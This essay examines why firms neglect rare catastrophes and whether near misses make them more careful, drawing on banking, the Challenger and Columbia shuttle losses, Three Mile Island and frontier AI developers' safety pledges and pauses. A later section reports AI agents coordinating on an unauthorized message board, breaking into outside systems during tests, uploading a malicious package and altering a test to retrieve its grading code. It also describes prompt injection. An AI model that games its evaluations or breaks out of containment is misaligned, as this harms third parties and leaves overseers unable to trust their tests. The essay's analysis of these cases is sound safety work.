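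Amodei (2026) also argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the risks depend on how companies build AI, and can be "very small" if companies make the right choices. This is compatible with an overall estimate of 10% to 25% if he expects some developers to choose badly.

Other leading developers have made similar statements. After Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later proposed common limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He said developers should not cross these limits until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI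 (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

Some developers say much less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the leaders of the French company Mistral consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Such dismissal does not prove that they are biased. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, largely leave the question of extreme risks to their government. Their silence is weak evidence of what their managers believe, because a company may think a danger is real but consider it the state's responsibility.

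### Promises made in advance

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. A framework is most useful if the company writes it early. By the time a model reaches a dangerous level, the company will have spent heavily on it and rivals may be close behind, so managers will have strong reasons to decide that the danger is acceptable. The Medici similarly banned lending to sovereigns, but their bank made such loans anyway.

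The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine developers using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for preventing the most extreme outcomes.

| Developer | Overall score | Existential safety | Has its own safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
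| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | no |

The grades measure what companies disclose as well as what they do, and four of the nine did not answer the institute's survey. Some reviewers have prominently warned about extreme AI risks, so they may set a high standard. But the gap between what companies say and do is visible even without the grades. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, endorsed the slowdown in September, yet in June the reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company.

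The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they came close to a danger line. Anthropic, which had promised to pause whatever its competitors did, now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what they do. The frameworks often lack measurable thresholds and truly independent audits, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule their own safety advisory group.

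These revisions are more likely a sign of concern than a sign that concern is fading. The developers probably weakened their pledges to pause because they could imagine having to keep them. A developer that treated the danger as zero would have had little reason to change its pledge, because it would have been sure it would never have to pause.

They may also have had a defensible reason. Suppose four developers each have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe next year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is about 11.5%. If one developer stops, the chance falls only to about 8.7%. That developer falls behind its competitors and still faces about three-quarters of the original risk. If all four stop, the risk disappears. So a company that takes the risk seriously may refuse to pause alone but gladly agree to pause with the others.

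Developers' public proposals follow this logic. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each wanted rivals in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company that wants a joint pause has good reason to insist that others take part, but no obvious reason to leave these terms undefined.

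### The six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic decided on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

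Amodei also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. If so, Anthropic acted on a danger without first suffering a loss, which a purely myopic company would not do. But an incident elsewhere had already helped convince him that the industry should slow down. One of the two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* was an attack that summer by OpenAI's agents on another company's computers.

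Other research at Anthropic continued, so the delay probably had little effect on the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group's model probably understates the effect slightly.

Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve future ones. This wait could matter more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of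 60 to 90 days, which is much longer than the one his own company is trying.

These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions, and six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a dangerous model even if the model arrived on almost the same date. Still, Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment. A few days, or even 37, is very little by comparison. This comparison is more telling than outside critics' complaints because it uses Amodei's own view of what would help and does not require knowing the true probability of a catastrophe.

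The delay did not obviously cost Anthropic much, either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, and a longer delay might have frightened investors. But a company that can take a small precaution without losing its investors' support has less excuse not to try a larger one.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

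Guttentag and Herring wrote about banks, so most of what follows is inference from their account. Trout makes the comparison with AI developers directly on only two points, the lack of a past accident and the influence of rivals who underestimate the risk.

| Condition in banking | Does it hold for AI developers? | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster in recent memory | Yes, but concern has not faded at every company | Trout for the condition, inference for the effect |
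| Managers treat the probability as zero | Not at Anthropic, possibly at some others | Inference from public statements |
| Managers expect to get out in time | Partly | Inference |
| Rivals ignore the risk | Partly | Trout, with evidence that complicates his argument |

Unlike bankers in the 1970s, who could forget an earlier wave of defaults, AI developers have never had a catastrophe. They have had serious incidents, which may keep them aware of the danger. Amodei's concern seems to have grown during the quiet period instead of fading, which is how a careful learner should respond when the system changes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, but that the situation had completely changed.

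AI developers most resemble banks in believing that they can stop in time. Citibank believed this about its short-term loans. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

Stopping in time requires a reliable warning. A bank could at least look up how much a country owed, but Anthropic has told investors that it may not get a reliable warning, because its models might hide their objectives or improve faster than its staff can evaluate them.

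The plan would also fail for a different reason than it did in banking. The danger for banks was that they would all leave at the same time. A cautious AI developer that stops early is still in danger if its rivals continue, because one of them can cause the catastrophe.

Careless rivals are a real concern, but the industry does not fit well with the simple version of the winner's curse, in which the company that most underestimates the risk leads the race. The three developers with the highest safety scores, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are also among the leaders in capability. Mistral and DeepSeek score much lower on safety and have not overtaken them. Differences in wealth may hide the effect, because rich companies can afford both better models and larger safety teams. The scores also would not show a mistake that all the leaders share.

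Competition can give a company a reason to take a risk even when the company sees the danger clearly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its competitors if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. Amodei had named this use of AI as his other reason for slowing down.

### Which part goes wrong

If Anthropic's managers misjudge anything, it is probably how easily they can control the danger. Amodei thinks that careful development can make the risks very small, and that slowing down by a year or two would help greatly. Lifland replies that this would take many years of slower progress. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that Amodei has to believe that good management can control the danger, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to set an example. Like the mortgage managers'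 faith in housing, this belief may be sincere and convenient. Amodei's motive does not show that he is wrong, and nobody can yet settle his disagreement with Lifland with data.

There is better evidence of inattention, because AI developers, like the banks of the 1970s, lack information they could obtain. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that no developer had run human uplift trials on its flagship model. These trials compare what people can do with and without an AI's help, for example in planning a biological attack. Many of OpenAI's staff had begun using its models before outside testers finished their work. No other developer disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use.

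Such precautions are far less burdensome than a long pause, so failing to take them is a stronger sign of neglect than refusing to pause. Lack of money does not explain this failure at Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. But even a short trial takes time, which developers are reluctant to lose. Developers have, however, given some dangers a good deal of attention. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for models that scheme against their developers, and two thought OpenAI had the broadest range of tests.

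The clearest gap is between how much risk developers estimate and what they do about it. A chief executive who gives extinction a 10% chance, says that a year's delay could greatly reduce it, and then delays progress by a few days has not forgotten the danger. He may think continuing is worth the risk. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and fears that authoritarian states would build it first if democracies stopped.

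Limited liability may also lead developers to neglect catastrophic risk. Trout finds little evidence that the largest developers would be unable to pay for the harm they cause, but he is considering liabilities of up to about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. A disaster costing hundreds of billions, like the one Amodei described in September, could exceed even Anthropic's $131 billion, though the company could raise more by selling shares.

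Limited liability is a poor explanation for neglecting extinction, because it protects only the owners' money. Executives who expect a 10% chance of extinction believe that they and their families might die, which gives them an even stronger personal reason to be careful than the mortgage managers had when they bought their own homes. But they can't remove the danger alone. In the earlier example, a developer that stops lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 11.5% to 8.7%, so its managers may fear the outcome, want everyone to slow down, and keep going until the others agree.

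## Do near misses make firms more careful?

A near miss is an event that could have caused a disaster but did not. Managers can read it as a warning, because it shows that the danger is real, or as reassurance, because the system held. Either reading can be reasonable, depending on what they already knew.

The chance of a disaster is the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the chance that each one ends badly. A near miss should raise a careful person's estimate of the rate and lower their estimate of the chance of a bad ending. Suppose the learner from the flood example, who starts by expecting one dangerous event in 25 years, also starts with a belief equivalent to having seen two such events, one of which ended in disaster. Their estimate of the yearly chance of disaster is then 4% × 1/2, or 2%. After a near miss in the first year, the estimated rate rises to 2/26, or 7.7%, and the estimated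 chance of a bad ending falls to 1/3, so the estimated yearly chance of disaster rises to about 2.6%.

If the learner had been certain that dangerous events come once in 25 years, the near miss would have taught them only that one of them ended well, and their estimate would have fallen from 2% to about 1.3%. So a homeowner in hurricane country can learn something reassuring when the house survives a storm, but a near miss of a kind that nobody expected should usually make people more worried.

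### Challenger and Columbia

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber O-rings did not seal properly in the cold. Engineers had first found heat damage on an O-ring after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981, and they found more after later flights. The design did not allow for any such damage, but all of those flights returned safely.

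In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because none has yet led to disaster. When engineers found a damaged O-ring, they analyzed it, concluded that enough of the ring remained to hold the seal, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. After that, they treated similar damage on other flights as within their experience, and only worse damage needed a new explanation.

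Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule. The rules let them redefine the damage as normal one step at a time. In her account, pressure to launch mattered mainly because it shaped what people at NASA, the American space agency, took for granted. The availability heuristic cannot explain this kind of neglect, because the engineers had recent and detailed evidence of the problem.

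The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized the reasoning behind these decisions. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring about a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. He also found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Even if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79%, so the shuttle's record before Challenger was only weak evidence for the managers' figure over the engineers'.

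The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers pointed out that O-rings had suffered damage on warm days too, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The discussion concentrated on these near misses and largely ignored the flights without damage, which hid the effect of the cold. When the commission later looked at all the flights, it found O-ring damage on all four with a joint temperature of 63°F or lower, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or higher.

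Seventeen years later, foam insulation came off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and damaged its heat shield, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Three months before Columbia's flight, a large piece had hit a booster on the shuttle Atlantis, and NASA had kept flying. The accident board compared the decisions on foam with those on O-rings and wrote that in both cases "flying with these flaws became routine and acceptable," according to International Business Times' *Kepler Malfunction, Orbiter Failures and Shuttle Disasters*.

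### How people judge a lucky escape

Historians of an accident know how it ended, which makes the earlier warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving different people the same decision with different outcomes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organizations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes.

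In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen describe an experiment in which students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a fictional manager named Chris, who was in charge of building an unmanned spacecraft. Chris skipped a review because he was short of time, and did not investigate a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused a problem, but that the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the right way relative to the sun. A third group read that it was facing the wrong way and was lost. Participants rated Chris as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, although the escape had exposed his mistake.

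A firm that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to investigate a near miss. A manager who reports one draws attention to an error in what everybody else has counted as a success.

A second experiment tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. One morning they learned of a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Driving therefore carried a 38% chance of losing the rover. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about the rover's earlier near misses. About 75% of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

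Both groups put the risk of wheel failure at 40%. The near misses seem to have made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it, which would not be disaster myopia in the strict sense. But participants may have repeated the official figure without fully believing it. If the true risk were 40%, the chance of surviving three storms would be about 22%, so someone who heard of three near misses could reasonably suspect the figure was too high.

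The way a near miss is described also affects how much risk people take. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) presented near misses either as disasters that did not happen or as disasters that almost happened. They tested people with varying amounts of real experience with such hazards, in settings that involved a household deciding whether to leave before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. In all three settings, people took more risk when they read about a disaster that did not happen, and describing it as one that almost happened counteracted this effect.

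Dillon calls the first kind "resilient" near misses and the second kind "vulnerable" ones. *Close encounters* explains that any sign of actual harm makes people more likely to see an escape as luck. Dillon thinks near misses affect people by changing how dangerous an event feels, not how likely they think it is. Later experiments with hurricane scenarios suggest that an escape without visible damage makes people more optimistic in general.

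A vulnerable near miss does not necessarily make people more careful than before. The risk consultant Peter Sandman notes in *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by the workplace health association AIHA, that people who read about a vulnerable near miss took about as many precautions as people who had heard of no near miss. People who read about a resilient near miss were less careful than either group. This suggests that a frightening description mostly cancels the reassurance of having escaped.

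Expertise does not seem to protect people much from complacency after near misses. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that professional risk experts, like the general public, took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods and hurricanes.

These were hypothetical choices, and real storms have produced weaker effects. In the summer of 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that summer. Dillon cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who studied whether the false alarm had made people ignore the next warning. They found that it had only a minor effect on decisions about Fran.

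### Learning from failure, and forgetting it

Companies that launch rockets offer a good test of organizational learning, because everybody can see whether a launch has worked. In *Failing to Learn?*, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied the industry's record and found that organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot those lessons more slowly. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) adds that organizations learned more from large failures than from small ones. If managers count a near miss as a success, they should learn little from it and soon forget what they learned.

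Luck can look like learning from failure. Suppose 100 companies each make two launches, every launch has a 50% chance of success, and nobody learns anything. About 50 companies will fail the first time, and about half of those will succeed the second time, so their success rate will rise from zero to about 50%. Among the companies that succeeded the first time, the rate will fall from 100% to about 50%. A careless researcher would conclude that failure had taught the first group a lesson and success had made the second complacent. Using each company's whole history, as Madsen and Desai did, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

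Fieldwork inside companies is less encouraging. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* contrasts the statistical results with the work of Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School. Executives usually tell her that 2% to 5% of their organization's failures deserve blame, but that the organization treats 70% to 90% as if they do. People who expect blame will hide their mistakes, and near misses are easier to hide than rocket explosions.

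The number of near misses that an organization records therefore depends partly on how hard it looks for them. *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (atesmeh, 2014) describes a study of NASA by Madsen and his colleagues, which found that staff recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety and when the project seemed important. Staff were reporting few near misses in the period when Columbia made its last flight. A drop in reports can thus result from declining attention, even though it looks like an improvement in safety.

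Even serious failures make firms more careful only for a time. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found that a serious error shifts a firm's attention to safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency and innovation. Over time, those goals regain their importance and attention to safety declines until the next error. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) offers this cycle as a reason why organizations as different as NASA and BP have repeated their mistakes.

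*After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports evidence from 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004. After a serious error with a drug, a company ran larger clinical trials and published more about the results. Francisco Polidoro said this effort later declined because the press and the public lost interest, other work such as launching new products or cutting costs came to seem more urgent, and the company's success in preventing a similar error gave it a false sense of security.

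Only the last of these reasons involves a mistaken belief about the danger. Suppose a drug company moves 20 of its 100 researchers from new products to safety. For a few years it loses little revenue, because its existing drugs still sell. When the patents on those drugs expire, the company has too few new ones to replace them, so it moves the 20 researchers back. Its managers may think another error is just as likely as before, but the company's trials and publications would not show whether they think so.

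### The safety body after Three Mile Island

American nuclear companies made their caution depend less on any one firm's memory. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The accident was a financial disaster for the owner, but very little radiation escaped, so it was a near miss for the public.

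The industry had already received a clear warning. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the staff noticed the problem in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wrote a memo warning that the same mistake at higher power could damage the core, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse incident was a resilient near miss of the kind Dillon describes, because it caused no harm.

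By the end of 1979, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects incident reports from every plant and passes on the lessons. It also sends teams, which include staff from rival companies, to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives hear one another's results in private, so a poor grade is embarrassing. It can also raise a plant's insurance costs. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators around the world set up a similar association, WANO. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* lists both among the private organizations that do important work in nuclear safety.

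The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because a serious accident at one plant could have led the public to demand that every plant close. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would similarly damage the reputation of every AI developer. It treats this as a collective action problem, since a developer that spends heavily on preventing such an accident bears the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit. INPO deals with the problem by letting nuclear companies check whether the others are doing their part.

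INPO did not end complacency. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the ignored 1977 warning originated, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin steel lining still held back the cooling water. The staff had seen acid deposits for years and considered them routine. So normalization of deviance can persist for years even in an industry that inspects itself, though the inspections probably helped elsewhere.

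### An unanswered warning about AI

Prompt injection is a well-known weakness of AI systems. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI system that reads the text follows them. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published in December 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked whether anyone would care about this weakness before it caused serious economic harm. He was responding to an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applied Vaughan's idea to companies that use AI.

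Rehberger argues that companies are coming to treat the output of language models as reliable although they know it is not. They let AI systems take important actions based on text an attacker could have written. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies gradually reduce human oversight or drop it, "because it worked last time." They mistake the absence of a successful attack for proof of good security.

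A few good years are weak evidence of safety, as they were with Citibank's foreign loans. The evidence is even weaker here because attackers choose when to strike and may wait until more companies have something worth stealing.

Rehberger draws an analogy with Challenger but does not measure how much oversight companies have given up. Some of the companies' growing trust in models may be justified, since the models have improved. To show that companies have normalized a danger, researchers would need to show that they relaxed their rules faster than the systems became more secure. Incidents at the AI developers themselves soon provided another test of how the industry responds to a warning.

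### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

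*AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's disclosure of a related incident. On July 19, five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed the settings of a test and retrieved its private grading code. This matters for the claim that developers could stop in time if they saw trouble coming, because they rely on tests for that warning and these agents had altered one.

The break-in was a real incident for Hugging Face and a near miss for everyone else. The investigation shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate an attack that no human has asked for, and agents with a more harmful aim could do the same. The break-in could also be read as reassuring, since the agents were only pursuing a good score and the damage was limited. By the reasoning at the start of this section, the warning deserves more weight than the reassurance, because few people had known that such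 events happened at all. OpenAI also called the break-in a "warning shot," according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

Other developers then disclosed incidents of their own. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during a test, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three. Meta and Google confirmed the reports.

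So many disclosures in so short a time might mean that the models had become more dangerous, since several developers had reached similar levels of skill at about the same time. Or the attack on Hugging Face may have led other companies to look harder at their own tests, as NASA's staff did when leaders emphasized safety. In that case, the rise in known incidents would partly reflect greater care.

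### What the companies changed

On August 18, the month after the break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). After a research model then gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. This second failure came about a month after OpenAI announced the first pause, so that pause evidently had not solved the problem of keeping models contained.

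The second pause led to more permanent changes, which OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before the public can.

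Anthropic's assessment is mainly a diagnosis and does not include a rule for what the company must do next time. The company blamed both the faulty set-up and the models. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Blaming only the set-up would have been more reassuring, because an engineer can correct a set-up quickly, while the models' behaviour is a harder problem. Anthropic later delayed training its next model, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

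| Company | Response | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training, announced in August | Nothing by itself |
| OpenAI | Pause in training and testing, September 20 to October 1 | Nothing by itself |
| OpenAI | Training without live internet access, central stop system, safety cases and reviews | Standing rules and equipment |
| Anthropic | Published assessment of four incidents | A diagnosis that could guide later training |
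| Meta and Google | Confirmed the incidents | A public record |

OpenAI's new rules are the strongest evidence that a near miss made an AI developer more careful. OpenAI responded to the model's internet access in September by stopping its most important work for eleven days. A company that had normalized the danger would have treated the access as a minor fault and carried on. The lasting rules came only after the second incident, when the company could no longer regard the first as isolated bad luck.

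But the company made these rules itself and can repeal them, as several developers have already done with their promises to pause. The nuclear operators had a separate body do the checking, which let rivals see if one of them was becoming careless. METR's investigation is a step toward outside checking, but it examined one incident after the fact and was not a regular inspection.

The law may also discourage companies from being so open again. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) explains that a single system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer a report. American aviation solves this by having NASA, which has no power to punish airlines, run a confidential system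 for reporting near misses. As of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted rules that require companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, and the European rules had not yet taken effect.

### Why it is too early to tell

About five months have passed since the attack on Hugging Face. Companies near a hurricane held extra cash for longer than that, and households that bought flood insurance after a flood also kept it for longer. If AI developers behave the same way, their caution should still be close to its peak.

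Suppose one developer's extra caution is permanent and another's halves every two years. After five months, the second developer would still have about 87% of its extra caution, and no outsider could measure a company's caution precisely enough to notice the difference. After six years, it would have only an eighth left, and the difference would be easy to see.

A few months without an incident would not show that the new rules work either. Suppose incidents happened at random at OpenAI about once every two months before the rules. Even if the rules had no effect, there would be about a 37% chance of two months passing without an incident.

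The rules have also not yet required OpenAI to give up much. Drug companies returned to their old habits when other goals became urgent. OpenAI would face similar pressure if a rival pulled ahead by training its models with live internet access, or if a review held up an important release. Keeping the rules under that pressure would be much better evidence that the company has become more careful than having kept them for two months.

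A rule can also last without preventing the next disaster. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joints, and they never caused another accident. But over the next 87 successful missions, shuttle managers grew used to the falling foam that later led to the loss of Columbia.

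## What makes firms act before a disaster?

NASA knew which part to redesign after Challenger, but a firm acting before a disaster has no failed part to examine. It must find the danger some other way and then pay to reduce it. Better risk estimates can help managers who underestimate a risk or have never thought about it, but managers who understand the risk and still do nothing need a rule or a charge that they cannot easily avoid.

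### Stating the risk over a longer period

A simple way to make people notice a small risk is to state the probability over many years instead of one. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Someone who ignores any probability below 5% would dismiss the yearly figure but not the 30-year one, although both describe the same risk.

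Slovic and colleagues made students more willing to wear seat belts by describing the risk of driving over a lifetime instead of a single trip. A person who makes 40,000 car trips in a lifetime has about a 1.1% chance of dying on one of them, based on their estimate of the risk per trip. However, willingness to wear a seat belt is weaker evidence than a change in behavior.

This method corrects the threshold heuristic but not a mistaken estimate. If a banker thinks a shock has a 0.01% chance of happening each year when it is 2%, they will calculate a 30-year risk of 0.3% instead of 45%. The 30-year risk may also matter little to a manager who expects to leave in three years. And managers can accept the larger figure without acting on it. A Japanese government panel expressed the earthquake risk off Fukushima as about 6% over 30 years rather than 0.2% a year, and TEPCO's executives still asked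 for more research.

### Catastrophe models and stress tests

When past losses are a poor guide, a firm can model how a disaster would unfold, as insurers did for hurricanes after Hurricane Andrew. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that such models cost more than simple statistics, so insurers mostly build them for risks that could cause very large losses. A firm also has to think of the danger first. In the 1990s, widely told stories about computers failing at the start of 2000 led insurers to exclude the damage from coverage and press customers to repair their systems. Insurers had not experienced such a disaster, and they probably acted because the stories made it easy to imagine.

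Regulators can encourage this. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) recommends making insurers work through AI disaster scenarios, as the federal terrorism insurance program does for attacks. Insurers can then at least decide whether to cover the danger and what to charge.

Stress tests do something similar for banks. A supervisor describes a severe recession or market crash, and each bank calculates whether its capital would cover the losses. The bank has to do this even if its managers think the scenario is impossible. Herring thinks such tests can substantially improve how banks analyze risk. Supervisors can adapt the tests to new dangers. They can also publish the results, which lets the public judge the supervisors as well as the banks.

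A stress test with a mild scenario can do harm. Suppose a bank with $10 billion of capital would lose $5 billion in a mild recession and $12 billion in a severe one. It passes a test based on the mild recession, and its managers take this as permission to increase lending by half without adding capital. The bank would then lose $7.5 billion in the mild recession and still pass, but $18 billion in the severe one.

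The British banks that Haldane described chose mild stress tests for themselves before 2008. If a supervisor chooses the scenario, banks do not need an incentive to run a severe test, but this does not help if a calm decade has made the supervisor complacent too.

Herring points out that stress tests, even those with severe scenarios, generally cannot capture feedback, such as when many banks sell the same assets at once and drive the price down further. The tests also usually cover only banks, although other lenders can take the same risks.

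### Saving in good years

From 2000 to 2016, Spain's central bank required banks to set aside money in good years, whether or not anyone expected a crisis. The amount was based on each bank's average losses over a whole economic cycle, and banks could draw on these reserves in bad years.

Suppose a bank with €100 billion of loans loses €0.25 billion in each of eight good years and €4 billion in each of two bad ones. Its average loss is €1 billion a year:

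| | Each good year | Each bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on loans | €0.25 billion | €4 billion |
| Charge against profit | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| Change in the reserve | +€0.75 billion | −€3 billion |

The reserve reaches €6 billion after eight good years, just enough for the two bad ones. Without the rule, the bank would report much higher profits in the good years, and those profits would tempt it and its rivals to lend more.

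Herring admires the rule because it was public and automatic, so supervisors did not have to bargain with profitable banks. The rule was in effect based on the assumption that bad years would come, however optimistic the managers were.

The size of the reserve was less reliable, because the central bank estimated the average loss using only the most recent cycle. If losses in the example rose to €8 billion in each bad year, the reserve would run out in the first. Herring thinks the Spanish reserves probably softened the losses in the financial crisis, but that nobody could have expected them to cover losses of that size.

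The reserves should also have supported lending in the crisis, since a bank that can draw on them has less need to cut its loans. Herring was uneasy about how far this works, because investors may become alarmed if a bank's reserves shrink just as its losses grow. So much else happened during the crisis that it may be impossible to tell how investors reacted in Spain.

The move toward common international accounting standards ended the Spanish rule, not opposition from banks. The central bank had been able to introduce the rule only because it controlled Spanish accounting standards.

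### Compulsory insurance for nuclear plants

Saving in advance works for losses a firm could eventually afford. A nuclear accident could cost far more than the plant's owner has, and in the 1950s private insurers refused to cover nuclear power on their own. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957.

Allen describes the system as having three layers. Each operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators pay into a common fund, including those whose plants are undamaged. The federal government backs both layers.

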